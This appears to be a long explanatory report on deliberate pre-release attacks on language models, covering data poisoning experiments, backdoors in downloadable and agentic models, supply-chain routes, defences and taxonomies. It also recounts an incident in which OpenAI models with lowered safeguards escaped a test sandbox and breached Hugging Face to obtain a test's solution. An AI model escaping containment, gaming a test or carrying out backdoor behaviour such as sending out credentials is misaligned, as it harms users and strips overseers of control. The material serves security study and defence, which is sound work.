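# Deliberate human attacks on AI systems before release

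## What counts as an attack before release

An attack before release is a deliberate human act against a large language model, its data, its software or its suppliers before the model is generally available. A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text how to continue or answer a piece of writing. Building one takes months and involves many organisations. The attacker may be a supplier, a contractor, a member of staff, a state or a stranger who runs a website. A flaw that an attacker plants in the training data can go unnoticed until customers use the finished product.

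### From raw text to a released model

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the making of a language model as a pipeline in which different organisations often carry out different parts. This means no single organisation controls everyone who can reach the model.

Developers first collect training data, copying text from across the public web because models improve with more of it. By one estimate that Vassilev and colleagues cite, a model with 520 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) may need 11 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of training text. Nobody reads all of that text, and anyone who can publish a web page can try to get text into the collection. Some datasets circulate as lists of web addresses, which attackers can target more precisely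 by buying some of the listed domains and replacing the pages, so that developers download the attacker's text. The dataset's publisher can guard against this by supplying a cryptographic hash of each page, a fingerprint that no longer matches if the content changes, but this doesn't protect against pages that were already malicious when the publisher listed them.

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, uses this mass of mostly public text. Outsiders have little direct access to this stage, but much of what the developer uses in it comes from outside. *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American non-profit MITRE, includes specialised chips, container registries (stores of ready-packed software) and deep-learning frameworks such as PyTorch among the things an attacker may tamper with. In a registry, for example, the attacker overwrites a trusted package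 with a manipulated one of the same name, and automated build systems fetch it. Staff with accounts on the training cluster can change the training code or the saved model directly, as can an outsider who steals the password to an account with enough privileges.

The next stage is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset to shape its behaviour. Commonly, people first write examples of ideal answers, and the model learns to imitate them. People then compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Developers often hire contractors and outside labelling firms for this work. Because the datasets are small, a corrupt contributor has far fewer honest examples to outweigh than in data from the open web. Vassilev and colleagues cite research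 in which poisoned human feedback allowed a single word or phrase to switch off a model's refusals.

During testing, staff and outside evaluators look for defects and dangerous capabilities. The finished model now exists as a set of files, which makes this an attractive time to steal it. Someone who can alter test results could also let a defect through. At least until recently, researchers had given this stage less attention than earlier ones. *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), a review commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, counted 22 publications on risks in data collection and preparation, compared with ten on validation and benchmarking.

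Many developers then run a limited preview, in which only selected customers or researchers can use the model, through accounts. Access now extends to those customers' employees and contractors, and to anyone who obtains their credentials. The last stage is general release, after which the public can send the model any input.

States can attack at more than one of these stages. A government can publish web pages like anyone else, but it can also recruit an employee, pressure a supplier or fund a long intrusion. The research organisation RAND grades a model's protection by the most capable attacker it can withstand, with the best-resourced states at the top of the scale.

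### What attackers want, and the terms for what they do

Security specialists sort attacks by three aims. An attack on integrity changes what the model does. An attack on confidentiality steals the model or its secrets, and an attack on availability wastes or stops the work.

Vassilev and colleagues use nearly the same scheme, but they call confidentiality "privacy" and add a fourth aim for generative systems, getting around the owner's restrictions on use. They define an availability attack as one that keeps people from getting timely access to a working system. That definition fits sabotage of a training run poorly, since a half-trained model has no users yet. Sabotage fits well in MITRE's broader category, Impact, which covers attempts to manipulate, interrupt or destroy AI systems and data.

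One kind of tampering can serve all three aims. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), a guide from the Japanese government's AI Safety Institute, describes someone modifying a model or its training program. The change may make the model memorise its training data and later leak it, cause the model to malfunction, or waste computing time.

A few terms recur throughout the subject:

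- Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. A thief with a copy needs no account with the developer, and can retrain the model to stop refusing requests.
- Data poisoning means planting or altering training examples so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. Someone might seed the web with false pages about a company so that a future model repeats them.
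- A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a model that appears only when a particular input is present. A coding assistant might write sound code until a request mentions a certain project, and then insert a security hole.
- A trigger is the word, phrase or other input that activates a backdoor, such as the project's name in that example.
- A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software, data or a service the target obtains from others. In late December 2022, in a case that MITRE cites, someone published a malicious package under a name on which test builds of PyTorch depended.
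- An insider is an employee, intern or contractor who misuses access that the organisation legitimately gave them. A contractor hired to rate answers might deliberately give the harmful ones high marks.

Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the later input. The attacker plants the behaviour before release and supplies the trigger afterwards. The trigger must be rare in ordinary use to work well, so routine testing will probably miss it.

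### Where the boundary runs

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's database, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, sorts more than 1,700 risks by whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. An attack before release is classed as human, intentional and pre-deployment. A risk that differs on any of these three points is a related problem that needs different defences.

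Most of the attacks that chatbot users have heard of do not count, because they happen after release. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get past a model's restrictions. A prompt injection exploits the way an application mixes its own instructions with untrusted text, for instance when an assistant reads a web page on which an attacker has hidden commands. Both target a released product and require no tampering with the model during development.

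An attack is deliberate, so accidents do not count. If tired labellers mark a thousand images wrongly, the model is harmed much as it would be by a poisoned dataset, but nobody attacked it. The two can be hard to tell apart afterwards because an accidental wrong label looks the same as a deliberate one. An investigator usually has to check who changed the data and when. A verifiable record of this, called provenance, is therefore useful even where it cannot prevent tampering.

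The definition excludes intrusions that no person directed. In July 2026 an intruder compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for much of the industry. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* summarises OpenAI's explanation that the intruder was its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model not yet released. OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards for an internal test of hacking ability. The models escaped their sealed test environment and tried to obtain the test's solution, entering Hugging Face through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in its data-processing system. If a person had ordered this, it would clearly be an attack on a supplier. It doesn't meet the definition because, although people set up the test and lowered the safeguards, no person directed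 the intrusion.

Limited preview is harder to classify. Vassilev and colleagues define the deployment stage as the point at which a model goes into real-world use, and they give access through an API (a connection for other programs) as an example. By that standard, a model in preview is already deployed. General availability is a more useful cutoff here, because during a preview the developer is still withholding the model from the public, often on purpose, and the list of admitted users is itself a safeguard. Someone who gets in without permission defeats that safeguard before release, even though the model is already running. A jailbreak by an admitted tester is a more doubtful case, because its timing meets the definition but its method is the same as that of any jailbreak after launch.

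An attack made after one model's release can also be an attack before the release of a later one. Many companies start from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, alter and republish. If an attacker republishes a doctored copy and a company builds a product on it, the attack came after the original model's release but before the product's. Retraining can have the same effect. AISI Japan assumes that a system may keep learning from what users type into it. If a developer allows this, a hostile conversation with the current version can become poisoned training data for the next.

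### How to state a threat model

A threat model describes the attacker that a defence is meant to work against. A usable one specifies the attacker's access, knowledge, aim and budget.

Access means what the attacker can change or query. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish, among other capabilities, control of some training data, control of the source code, control of the model itself, and the ability to query the model. Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the system fully, including its training data and design, to black-box, where the attacker knows little or nothing beyond what ordinary use reveals. Grey-box attackers fall in between. The aim should be specific enough that a test can show whether the attacker achieved it. Budget covers money, time, skilled people and, for poisoning, the number of examples the attacker can plant. Budget often determines whether an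 attack is realistic, although it is not one of the five dimensions by which Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks.

A threat model might describe an outsider who wants the model to produce nonsense whenever a chosen phrase appears. This attacker knows nothing about the model or the developer's data filters, but can place a few hundred documents on web pages that the developer will collect. Another threat model might describe an engineer who wants a training run to fail without anyone noticing. The engineer has write access to the training code and full knowledge of the system, but no resources beyond their own working hours. Filtering web text may help against the outsider, but it does nothing to stop the engineer, so the developer also needs code review and logs of who changed what.

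Before release, attackers tend to know either very little about the model or nearly everything. The public cannot query an unreleased model, so someone who plants poisoned data on the web has almost no information about it and cannot check whether the attack worked. Staff have close to the full knowledge assumed in the white-box case, which researchers usually treat as a deliberately pessimistic assumption.

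Precision matters here because, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the strongest kind of security proof found in cryptography, and most defences are used because they seem to work in practice. A successful trial is evidence that a defence can stop the attacker in that trial, but a better-informed or better-funded attacker may still get through.

### The public classifications

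The March 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy divides attacks first by type of system (predictive or generative) and then by the attacker's goal. It is voluntary guidance, and its glossary is probably the most convenient source of standard definitions. In *Securing AI Systems*, a paper from Japan's institute, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) complain that the taxonomy's categories overlap. Model poisoning, for instance, has three separate identifiers depending on the system and the goal. Their paper instead sorts attacks by technique, into eleven types. The second edition of the institute's guide, from April 2026, lists twelve types and assigns them to four points of attack: training, the model, its inputs and its outputs. Only two of the twelve, data poisoning and model poisoning, mainly target training.

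ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions. It groups techniques under 16 tactics, which are attackers' goals, such as initial access or exfiltration. MITRE draws the entries from observed attacks and from realistic demonstrations by security teams. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS moved to monthly updates in 2026 and added a maturity filter, which separates emerging techniques from established ones. In its July 2026 data, ATLAS labels supply-chain compromise through software, data or models "Realized", compromise of a container registry "Demonstrated", and hardware tampering only "Feasible". These labels cover AI systems of every kind, so "Realized" is not evidence that anyone has used the technique against a leading developer's unreleased model.

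The differences in coverage matter more than the differences in vocabulary:

| Act before release | NIST | ATLAS | AISI Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents in training data | Data poisoning | Poison Training Data | Data Poisoning |
| Downloadable model with a backdoor | Model poisoning, under supply-chain attacks | AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model | Model Poisoning |
| Malicious code in a software package | Ordinary cybersecurity, outside its scope | AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Software | Outside its scope, unless the code travels with a model (Code Injection) |
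| Sabotage of the training code | Source code control, as an attacker's capability | Impact; Valid Accounts if the attacker stole a login | Model Poisoning, through a modified training program |
| Theft of weights by breaking into a network | Ordinary cybersecurity, outside its scope | Exfiltration | Outside its scope |

NIST and AISI Japan leave out conventional intrusions on the ground that other guidance covers them. DSIT similarly counts a weakness as an AI vulnerability only if it would not exist without the AI. This keeps a catalogue focused, but a developer who worked only from the NIST and AISI Japan lists would find no entry for the plain theft of an unreleased model.

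Eight cases follow. In one experiment, about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, which shows what an outsider with a small budget can do to pretraining. Backdoors in downloadable models are also a problem for companies that build on other people's work. The sabotage of training at ByteDance by an intern is an insider attack. The compromise of the software library LiteLLM and the breach at Mercor, a firm that supplies contractors for AI training, concern suppliers. Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview is a borderline case because the model was in limited preview. The report also uses RAND's security levels to measure how well OpenAI and Anthropic protect their weights. A blind audit, in which examiners did not know what objective others had planted in a model, concerns detection after the fact. The last case covers what the EU AI Act and several US state laws require developers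 to do about such attacks.

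## The 250-document experiment on poisoned training data

About 250 poisoned documents can plant a simple backdoor in a language model, and the number hardly changes when the model and its training data become twenty times larger. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published this result in October 2025 in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an impractical amount of text for a large model. The researchers tested that assumption in what they describe as the largest pretraining poisoning experiments at the time.

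### How the researchers ran the test

The team trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, from 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. Earlier research had found that this ratio makes the best use of a given computing budget. To separate the effects of data and model size, the researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the training data, and used three random seeds for each setup, for 72 models in all.

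Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then the trigger, then randomly chosen tokens. A model that has learned the association writes normally until a prompt contains the trigger, and then produces gibberish. Security researchers call this a denial-of-service backdoor because it makes the model useless for any prompt containing the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose it largely because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with dangerous requests shows up only after later training has taught the model to refuse them.

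To recognise gibberish automatically, the team used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. At every position in a text, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came at position i, the perplexity of a text of N tokens is

exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

A passage has a perplexity of 10 if the model gave every token in it a probability of one in ten. Perplexity is low for fluent text and very high for random tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the average by more than 50, because text with a rise that large was noticeably broken.

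The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Halving or doubling the clean data made little difference. The backdoors also appeared at about the same stage of each run, when the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text. The team tested no number between 100 and 250, so 250 is only the smallest number they saw work, for one easy behaviour.

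### Why the count matters more than the percentage

The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens each, so 250 came to about 420,000 tokens. The table compares this fixed number of documents with the number an attacker would need if poisoning required 0.1% of the training data, as previously assumed.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
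|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

If attackers had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, developers would gain protection just by collecting more text. One estimate gives 11 trillion training tokens for a model of 520 billion parameters, and 0.1% of that would be about 6.5 million documents of this length. But if attackers need only a fixed number of documents, their task stays the same size while the number of web pages where they could plant text keeps growing. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning becomes easier as models scale up, but they are extrapolating from four model sizes, the largest far smaller than the leading commercial models.

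The explanation for the pattern is still a hypothesis. During training, software runs a batch of text through the model and adjusts the weights slightly to make that text more probable. Each adjustment is called a gradient step. In a second set of experiments, models needed more poisoned examples when the researchers packed many of them into each batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. Packing fifty poisoned examples into one batch produces only one such step, instead of the fifty produced by putting each example in a separate batch.

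This would explain why extra clean batches don't raise the number of poisoned documents required, but not why they fail to erase what the model learned from the poisoned batches. A plausible reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so nothing in it contradicts the association.

### Other behaviours and later stages of training

The second set of experiments used Pythia 6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints (saved copies from different points in its training). This let the researchers resume training partway through instead of starting from scratch. They also changed the planted behaviour so that the trigger would make the model switch from English to German instead of producing noise. A clean switch of language is closer to the kind of controlled change an attacker would probably want.

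Here too, models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Resuming training from an early, middle or very late checkpoint made no difference, and four batches made up entirely of poisoned examples were enough for the attack to work each time. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed, so a developer who checked only general ability would have seen nothing wrong.

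Further training on clean data weakened the backdoor. Over at least 1,700 clean steps, the attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs on which the model did what the attacker intended) slowly fell from nearly 100%. How fast it fell depended on how the team had distributed the poison earlier, but they made only three comparisons and drew no general rule from them.

For fine-tuning, the researchers turned to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. They taught it to refuse harmful requests, except when the trigger followed the request. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had very little effect on the number of poisoned examples required. The equation they fitted to the results is

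s = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where s is the attack success rate, n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. According to this equation, a dataset a hundred times larger requires only about three more poisoned examples for the same success rate. Souly and colleagues warn that quite different equations can fit the same range of data, so the formula is a description of these runs and a poor basis for prediction.

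They found a similar pattern with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples raised the success rate of the language-switching backdoor above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The number needed depended much more on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, and ranged from 20 to 90 across the settings they tried. An outsider can't know a developer's learning rate, so a real attacker would have to plant many extra examples.

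*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) later found that the amount of clean data also matters in fine-tuning. The planted behaviour was answering Michael in German, and training on poisoned examples alone hardly worked. Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, showed the behaviour 0% of the time after training on 15,000 poisoned examples with no clean data. Adding clean data strengthened the effect up to a point, but when there were few poisoned examples, too much clean data weakened it again. With 100,000 clean examples, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the behaviour, and 400 were too few. The success rate began to drop when batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average.

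That fits badly with the pretraining result. The 13-billion-parameter run had about one poisoned document per billion tokens. Pythia's batches hold about two million tokens, so at that batch size roughly 500 batches would pass between one poisoned document and the next, yet the attack worked. The stage of training, the behaviour or the settings may explain the difference. For fine-tuning, at least, the amount of clean data can matter too.

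### Whether planted text would reach a training set

Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data. A real attacker has to get them there through the web, which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 was practical. One route was to buy expired domains that appeared in a dataset's list of web addresses. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M this way for about $60, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. Carlini's team also argued that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which Souly and colleagues equate to about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset.

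Both routes go through a few well-known sources that a developer can watch. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined the comment sections of ordinary websites, which are harder to watch. They worked with saved pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the text for open datasets. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments in the saved copies with their own text. They then ran the pages through the text extraction and filters behind Dolma 3, a later version of the same dataset.

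Most of the text did not reach the final dataset. Only 3.4% of the pages had comments, and text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the remaining pages, 28.8% passed the format rules, 40.4% of those passed the language filter, and 47.1% of those passed the quality filter, so 5.5% passed all three. Multiplying these rates (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives about 0.13%, which means an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the dataset. Graf and colleagues allow for a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and consider that feasible with automated commenting.

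This estimate probably overstates an attacker's chances. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, and nobody has shown that 250 pages with short comments would have the same effect. Some websites have protections against automated posting that the researchers could not see in saved pages. The filters also came from one open dataset, and a commercial developer may use stricter ones. However, a determined attacker can test text against the public filters first and pick websites that are likely to pass.

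Developers can also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed gibberish poison, the type used in the 250-document experiment, but about two-thirds of planted false claims came through with their meaning intact. They also tested online advertisements as a route for getting poison into training data. This failed because the crawler's saved copy of a page doesn't include the advertisement's text.

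### Whether a backdoor would survive until release

Souly and colleagues say they did not test whether their backdoors would persist through realistic fine-tuning and safety training. German had stood in for harmful output, so they simulated safety training by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. This reduced the attack success rate on Pythia almost to zero. On GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples reduced it to below 30%. The simulation favoured the defender because the training targeted the behaviour that the attacker had planted, and real developers don't know what that behaviour is.

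Other experiments also found that later training can deactivate a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on pairs of better and worse answers did this to a backdoor from an earlier round of fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one brand over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the largest model favoured the attacker's brand in 71.5% of comparisons, 19 percentage points more than a clean model of the same size. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the difference to 2.6 points. The larger models lost a larger share of the effect than the smaller ones.

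Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a much more worrying result in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They built agents, models that can run commands on a user's computer, and planted a backdoor that made the agents download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. They put all the poison in the pretraining data, and the backdoor survived three later rounds of clean training. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, a trigger that occurs naturally in users' requests set off the attack at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. This measure suits an attacker who needs only one victim among many users. When the trigger was a rare string, the figure was 10.5%. The agents never ran the harmful command on a set of ordinary command-line requests without the trigger, and their scores on general benchmarks matched those of clean models.

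These percentages come from poisoning 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, or 100 million tokens, which is about 500,000 documents of the length Hu and colleagues used. When they cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare-string trigger produced the harmful action on 1.4% of prompts, in a single run. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens in total, slightly more than the 250 documents that reliably made models output gibberish in the earlier study. Hu and colleagues did not try the more effective trigger with 2,500 documents, so it is still unclear how many documents a dangerous backdoor requires, but the number seems to be well above 250.

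The other gap in the evidence concerns model size. The 2026 experiments that poisoned pretraining used smaller models than the original study, mostly because training from scratch is expensive. Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose with every increase in size from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and they expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable. The brand experiment, however, suggests that less of the attack's effect remains after fine-tuning in larger models. Evidence above 13 billion parameters comes from fine-tuning. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested an attack on twelve models of 2 to 32 billion parameters, aiming to make them mention a chosen entity when they performed certain tasks. With ten poisoned examples out of about a thousand, the attack succeeded 38.8% of the time on average, and its success rate had no consistent relationship to model size.

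Accounts of the 250-document study often leave out these limits. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* says that attackers need only post 250 documents online to put a backdoor in a model "of any size". The largest model the study tested in pretraining had 13 billion parameters, and the experiment did not involve posting anything online. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the result more accurately, as making data poisoning more plausible without proving that 250 documents could teach a leading model something as complex as stealing data.

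### Poison Fountain and the Pravda network

People are already trying to poison training data outside the laboratory. A campaign called Poison Fountain began in January 2026 with the open aim of damaging AI models. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) reports that the organisers ask website owners to link to pages of deliberately incorrect or harmful information, so that crawlers gathering training data will collect them. An anonymous source interviewed by The Register and cited by Futurism said the campaign's members work for major US AI companies. Even if that is true, the method needs no inside access, since anyone with a website can take part.

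Poison Fountain wants models to become worse in general, which is a different goal from planting a backdoor, and the 250-document result gives it little support. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much a model's perplexity on clean text increases when part of its training data is corrupt. They found approximately

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a are constants that depend on the model and on how long it has trained. Here the share is what counts. As it approaches zero, so does the damage, and Halder and colleagues had to use larger shares than backdoor researchers do in order to study the effect. A campaign of this kind would have to supply a noticeable fraction of what a developer trains on, and keep supplying more as datasets grow. Futurism likewise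 presents the harm as something that could happen in theory, at a large enough scale. An opinion piece in TechRadar objects that such campaigns add false information to a web that people use too.

The Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites, has published far more text, amounting to millions of articles, with the help of AI tools. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, considers it almost certain that the network exists partly to influence what language models say. Popular chatbots have cited its sites, which commentators often take as proof that the network has poisoned the chatbots' training.

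Many chatbots search the web while they answer, so a citation doesn't prove that the cited page was in the training data. One journalist posted an invented ranking of tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, and leading chatbots were repeating it in less than 24 hours. Live search explains this much better than poisoned training does, because developers don't collect data, train a model and release it in a day. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* nevertheless presents the episode as poisoned training. The distinction matters for defence because a developer can block a website from search results at once, while removing something from a model's weights takes more training.

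DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looks for evidence about training itself. By November 2025 Common Crawl had archived roughly 40,000 of the Pravda network's English-language pages, up from 37 a year earlier. That is a tiny share of an archive whose monthly releases each hold about 2 billion items, but it is far more than 250 documents. DFRLab acknowledges that an archived page may not end up in any particular model, because developers filter what they take. The researchers could not check for Pravda material directly because the large open model they used, Llama 3.1 405B Base, has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before most of the network's articles existed.

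They instead tested whether the model could continue older propaganda articles word for word when given the opening. It reproduced almost all of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It could not reproduce material from Reliable Russian News, a site run by another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Pages from Glassbridge, a network that spreads Chinese state media, were mostly archived without their content, for the same technical reason that advertisements are. State propaganda has therefore got into at least one model's training data. But the RT article was ordinary publishing, and its presence doesn't show whether anyone intended to poison a model.

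DFRLab goes beyond its evidence when it says that a full and very expensive retraining is the only remedy once harmful content is in the weights. Souly et al. and Graf et al. both found that additional clean training weakened what they had planted. This may not work for every kind of poison, as the agent experiments show, but it is worth trying before retraining from scratch.

### Defences in the training data

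Filtering, the obvious defence, is harder when an attack needs only a fixed number of documents. If an attacker gets 1,000 suitable documents into the raw data, a filter that removes 70% of them leaves 300, still more than the 250 that worked. The attacker can also respond to a better filter by planting more. Filtering therefore makes an attack more difficult, perhaps considerably, but only a filter that catches nearly everything would prevent one.

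Current filters fall far short of that when the poison looks like normal text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports results for several methods, including a language model that judged the quality of each example, on a dataset of 100 poisoned and 5,040 harmless examples. Most of the set-ups found none of the poison. The best one missed more than half of it and had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 means flagging every poisoned example and nothing else. The poisoned examples were hard to detect because they were relevant to the subject and inoffensive. Gibberish should be easier to find, and the quality filters that developers already use may well remove some of it.

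Examining the dataset as a whole can help, because poisoned examples have to push the model in the same direction and so tend to share a pattern even when each one looks harmless. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter that searches collections of captioned images for such patterns and needs no advance estimate of how much poison there is. In tests on 19 configurations, it suppressed a range of attacks and kept much more clean data than some competing defences. However, it also removed harmless data from collections that contained no poison, and an attacker who knows the method can adapt to it. It is not yet known whether the approach would work on trillions of tokens of text.

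Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, had no effect on how much of the planted text survived in Graf and colleagues' test. They compared whole documents, and a page with an added comment still differs from every other page. Matching smaller passages would catch identical comments posted in many places, but an attacker can have a language model word each one differently.

Integrity checks such as cryptographic hashes would have exposed the swapped content on expired domains, but not comments planted before the publisher listed the page. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of the same page from successive crawls, treating new user comments as suspect, separating comments from the main text before filtering, and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Website owners can help by requiring accounts and limiting how fast people can post. When contractors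 supply fine-tuning data, the developer can at least find out who wrote each example.

Some protection has to come after the data stage. Hu and colleagues favour limiting what an agent can do, for instance by running it in a sealed environment and asking a person to confirm risky commands, because any backdoor of the kind they built must eventually issue a command. Developers can also search a finished model for backdoors, which is a separate line of research. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the poison first, so the defender can inspect both the dataset and the model knowing how such attacks work.

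RAND's *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) divides generative AI systems into their components and identifies 31 classes of vulnerability. It also concludes that training data carries the greatest overall risk of the components examined, because a weakness that enters there can persist through every later use of the model. This ranking comes from an analysis of how the systems are built and does not measure how often attackers succeed. The report regards many of the weaknesses as only partly patchable and recommends strict governance of datasets and records of where the data came from. Such records would not reveal that a page is poisoned, but they would let a developer who has found one poisoned page trace the rest of the material from the same source and remove it before the next training run.

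## Backdoors planted in downloadable models

An attacker can plant a backdoor by downloading a finished open-weight model, fine-tuning it on their own examples and publishing the result. This is much cheaper than pretraining and doesn't require getting poisoned text into a developer's training data. The attacker also chooses every example and can check that the backdoor works before publishing the model. Several security companies demonstrated such attacks in 2026. Researchers can now find some of these backdoors but have no general way to show that a model is free of them.

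### The Semgrep demonstration

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear described altering an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. She lectures in cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for Semgrep, which sells tools for finding security flaws in code. As a harmless test, she first fine-tuned a model to write JavaScript names in one style (user_name) even when her instructions asked for another (userName). When that worked, she tried what she called a real backdoor. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, which draws on a report in The Register, ten poisoned examples were enough to make the model reliably write code open to remote code execution, a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine.

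Neither Digital Trends nor *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, an article on the French site Developpez, names the model or says how many prompts Paxton-Fear tested or what share of the answers contained the flaw. Both report, without figures, that larger models were easier to poison. In *PoisonForge*, by contrast, model size had no consistent effect, and most attacks with ten poisoned examples failed. Ten examples may well have been enough for Paxton-Fear's simpler task, but that number is a poor guide to how many other attacks need.

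Neither account mentions a trigger. If the model wrote insecure code in response to every request, the company using it could find the problem by checking a sample of its output. A trigger would make the attack much harder to notice.

Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues in general terms that buyers cannot inspect a model as they would ordinary software, and calls for independent auditors. It does not describe the experiment. Semgrep stands to profit from concern about insecure code, but it acknowledges that there is no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model.

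### A backdoor tested in a coding agent

A second security company, ProjectDiscovery, published much fuller results in October 2026. *How abliterated models can get you pwned* describes how the company planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 7.6 billion parameters. The company fine-tuned the model on 625 examples of a coding agent responding to requests. In 125 of these, the user's message ended with a trigger phrase, and the agent downloaded and ran a program from an address that ProjectDiscovery controlled. The company then ran the model in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. When the trigger appeared, the agent sent the project's stored credentials to a server.

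The backdoor worked on all 50 prompts with the trigger, and the model chose the correct action on all 50 without it. Fifty successes in fifty trials are statistically consistent with a true success rate as low as about 94%, but a thief may need only one success. Training took about two and a half hours, and the whole project cost less than $50.

ProjectDiscovery had first tried a model with 1.5 billion parameters. With 15 poisoned examples among 1,500, the backdoor worked on 75% to 98% of triggered prompts, depending on the training run, and the model still handled at least 99% of clean prompts correctly. The company suggests that its result with the larger model fits the earlier finding that the number of poisoned examples needed stays roughly constant as models grow. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because the larger model also had a harder task, choosing among eleven tools instead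 of two.

The altered model contained only the address of the malicious program. Whoever controls that address can replace the program months later without changing the model. An examiner who found the backdoor before release would learn that the model downloads something, but not what it will download in future.

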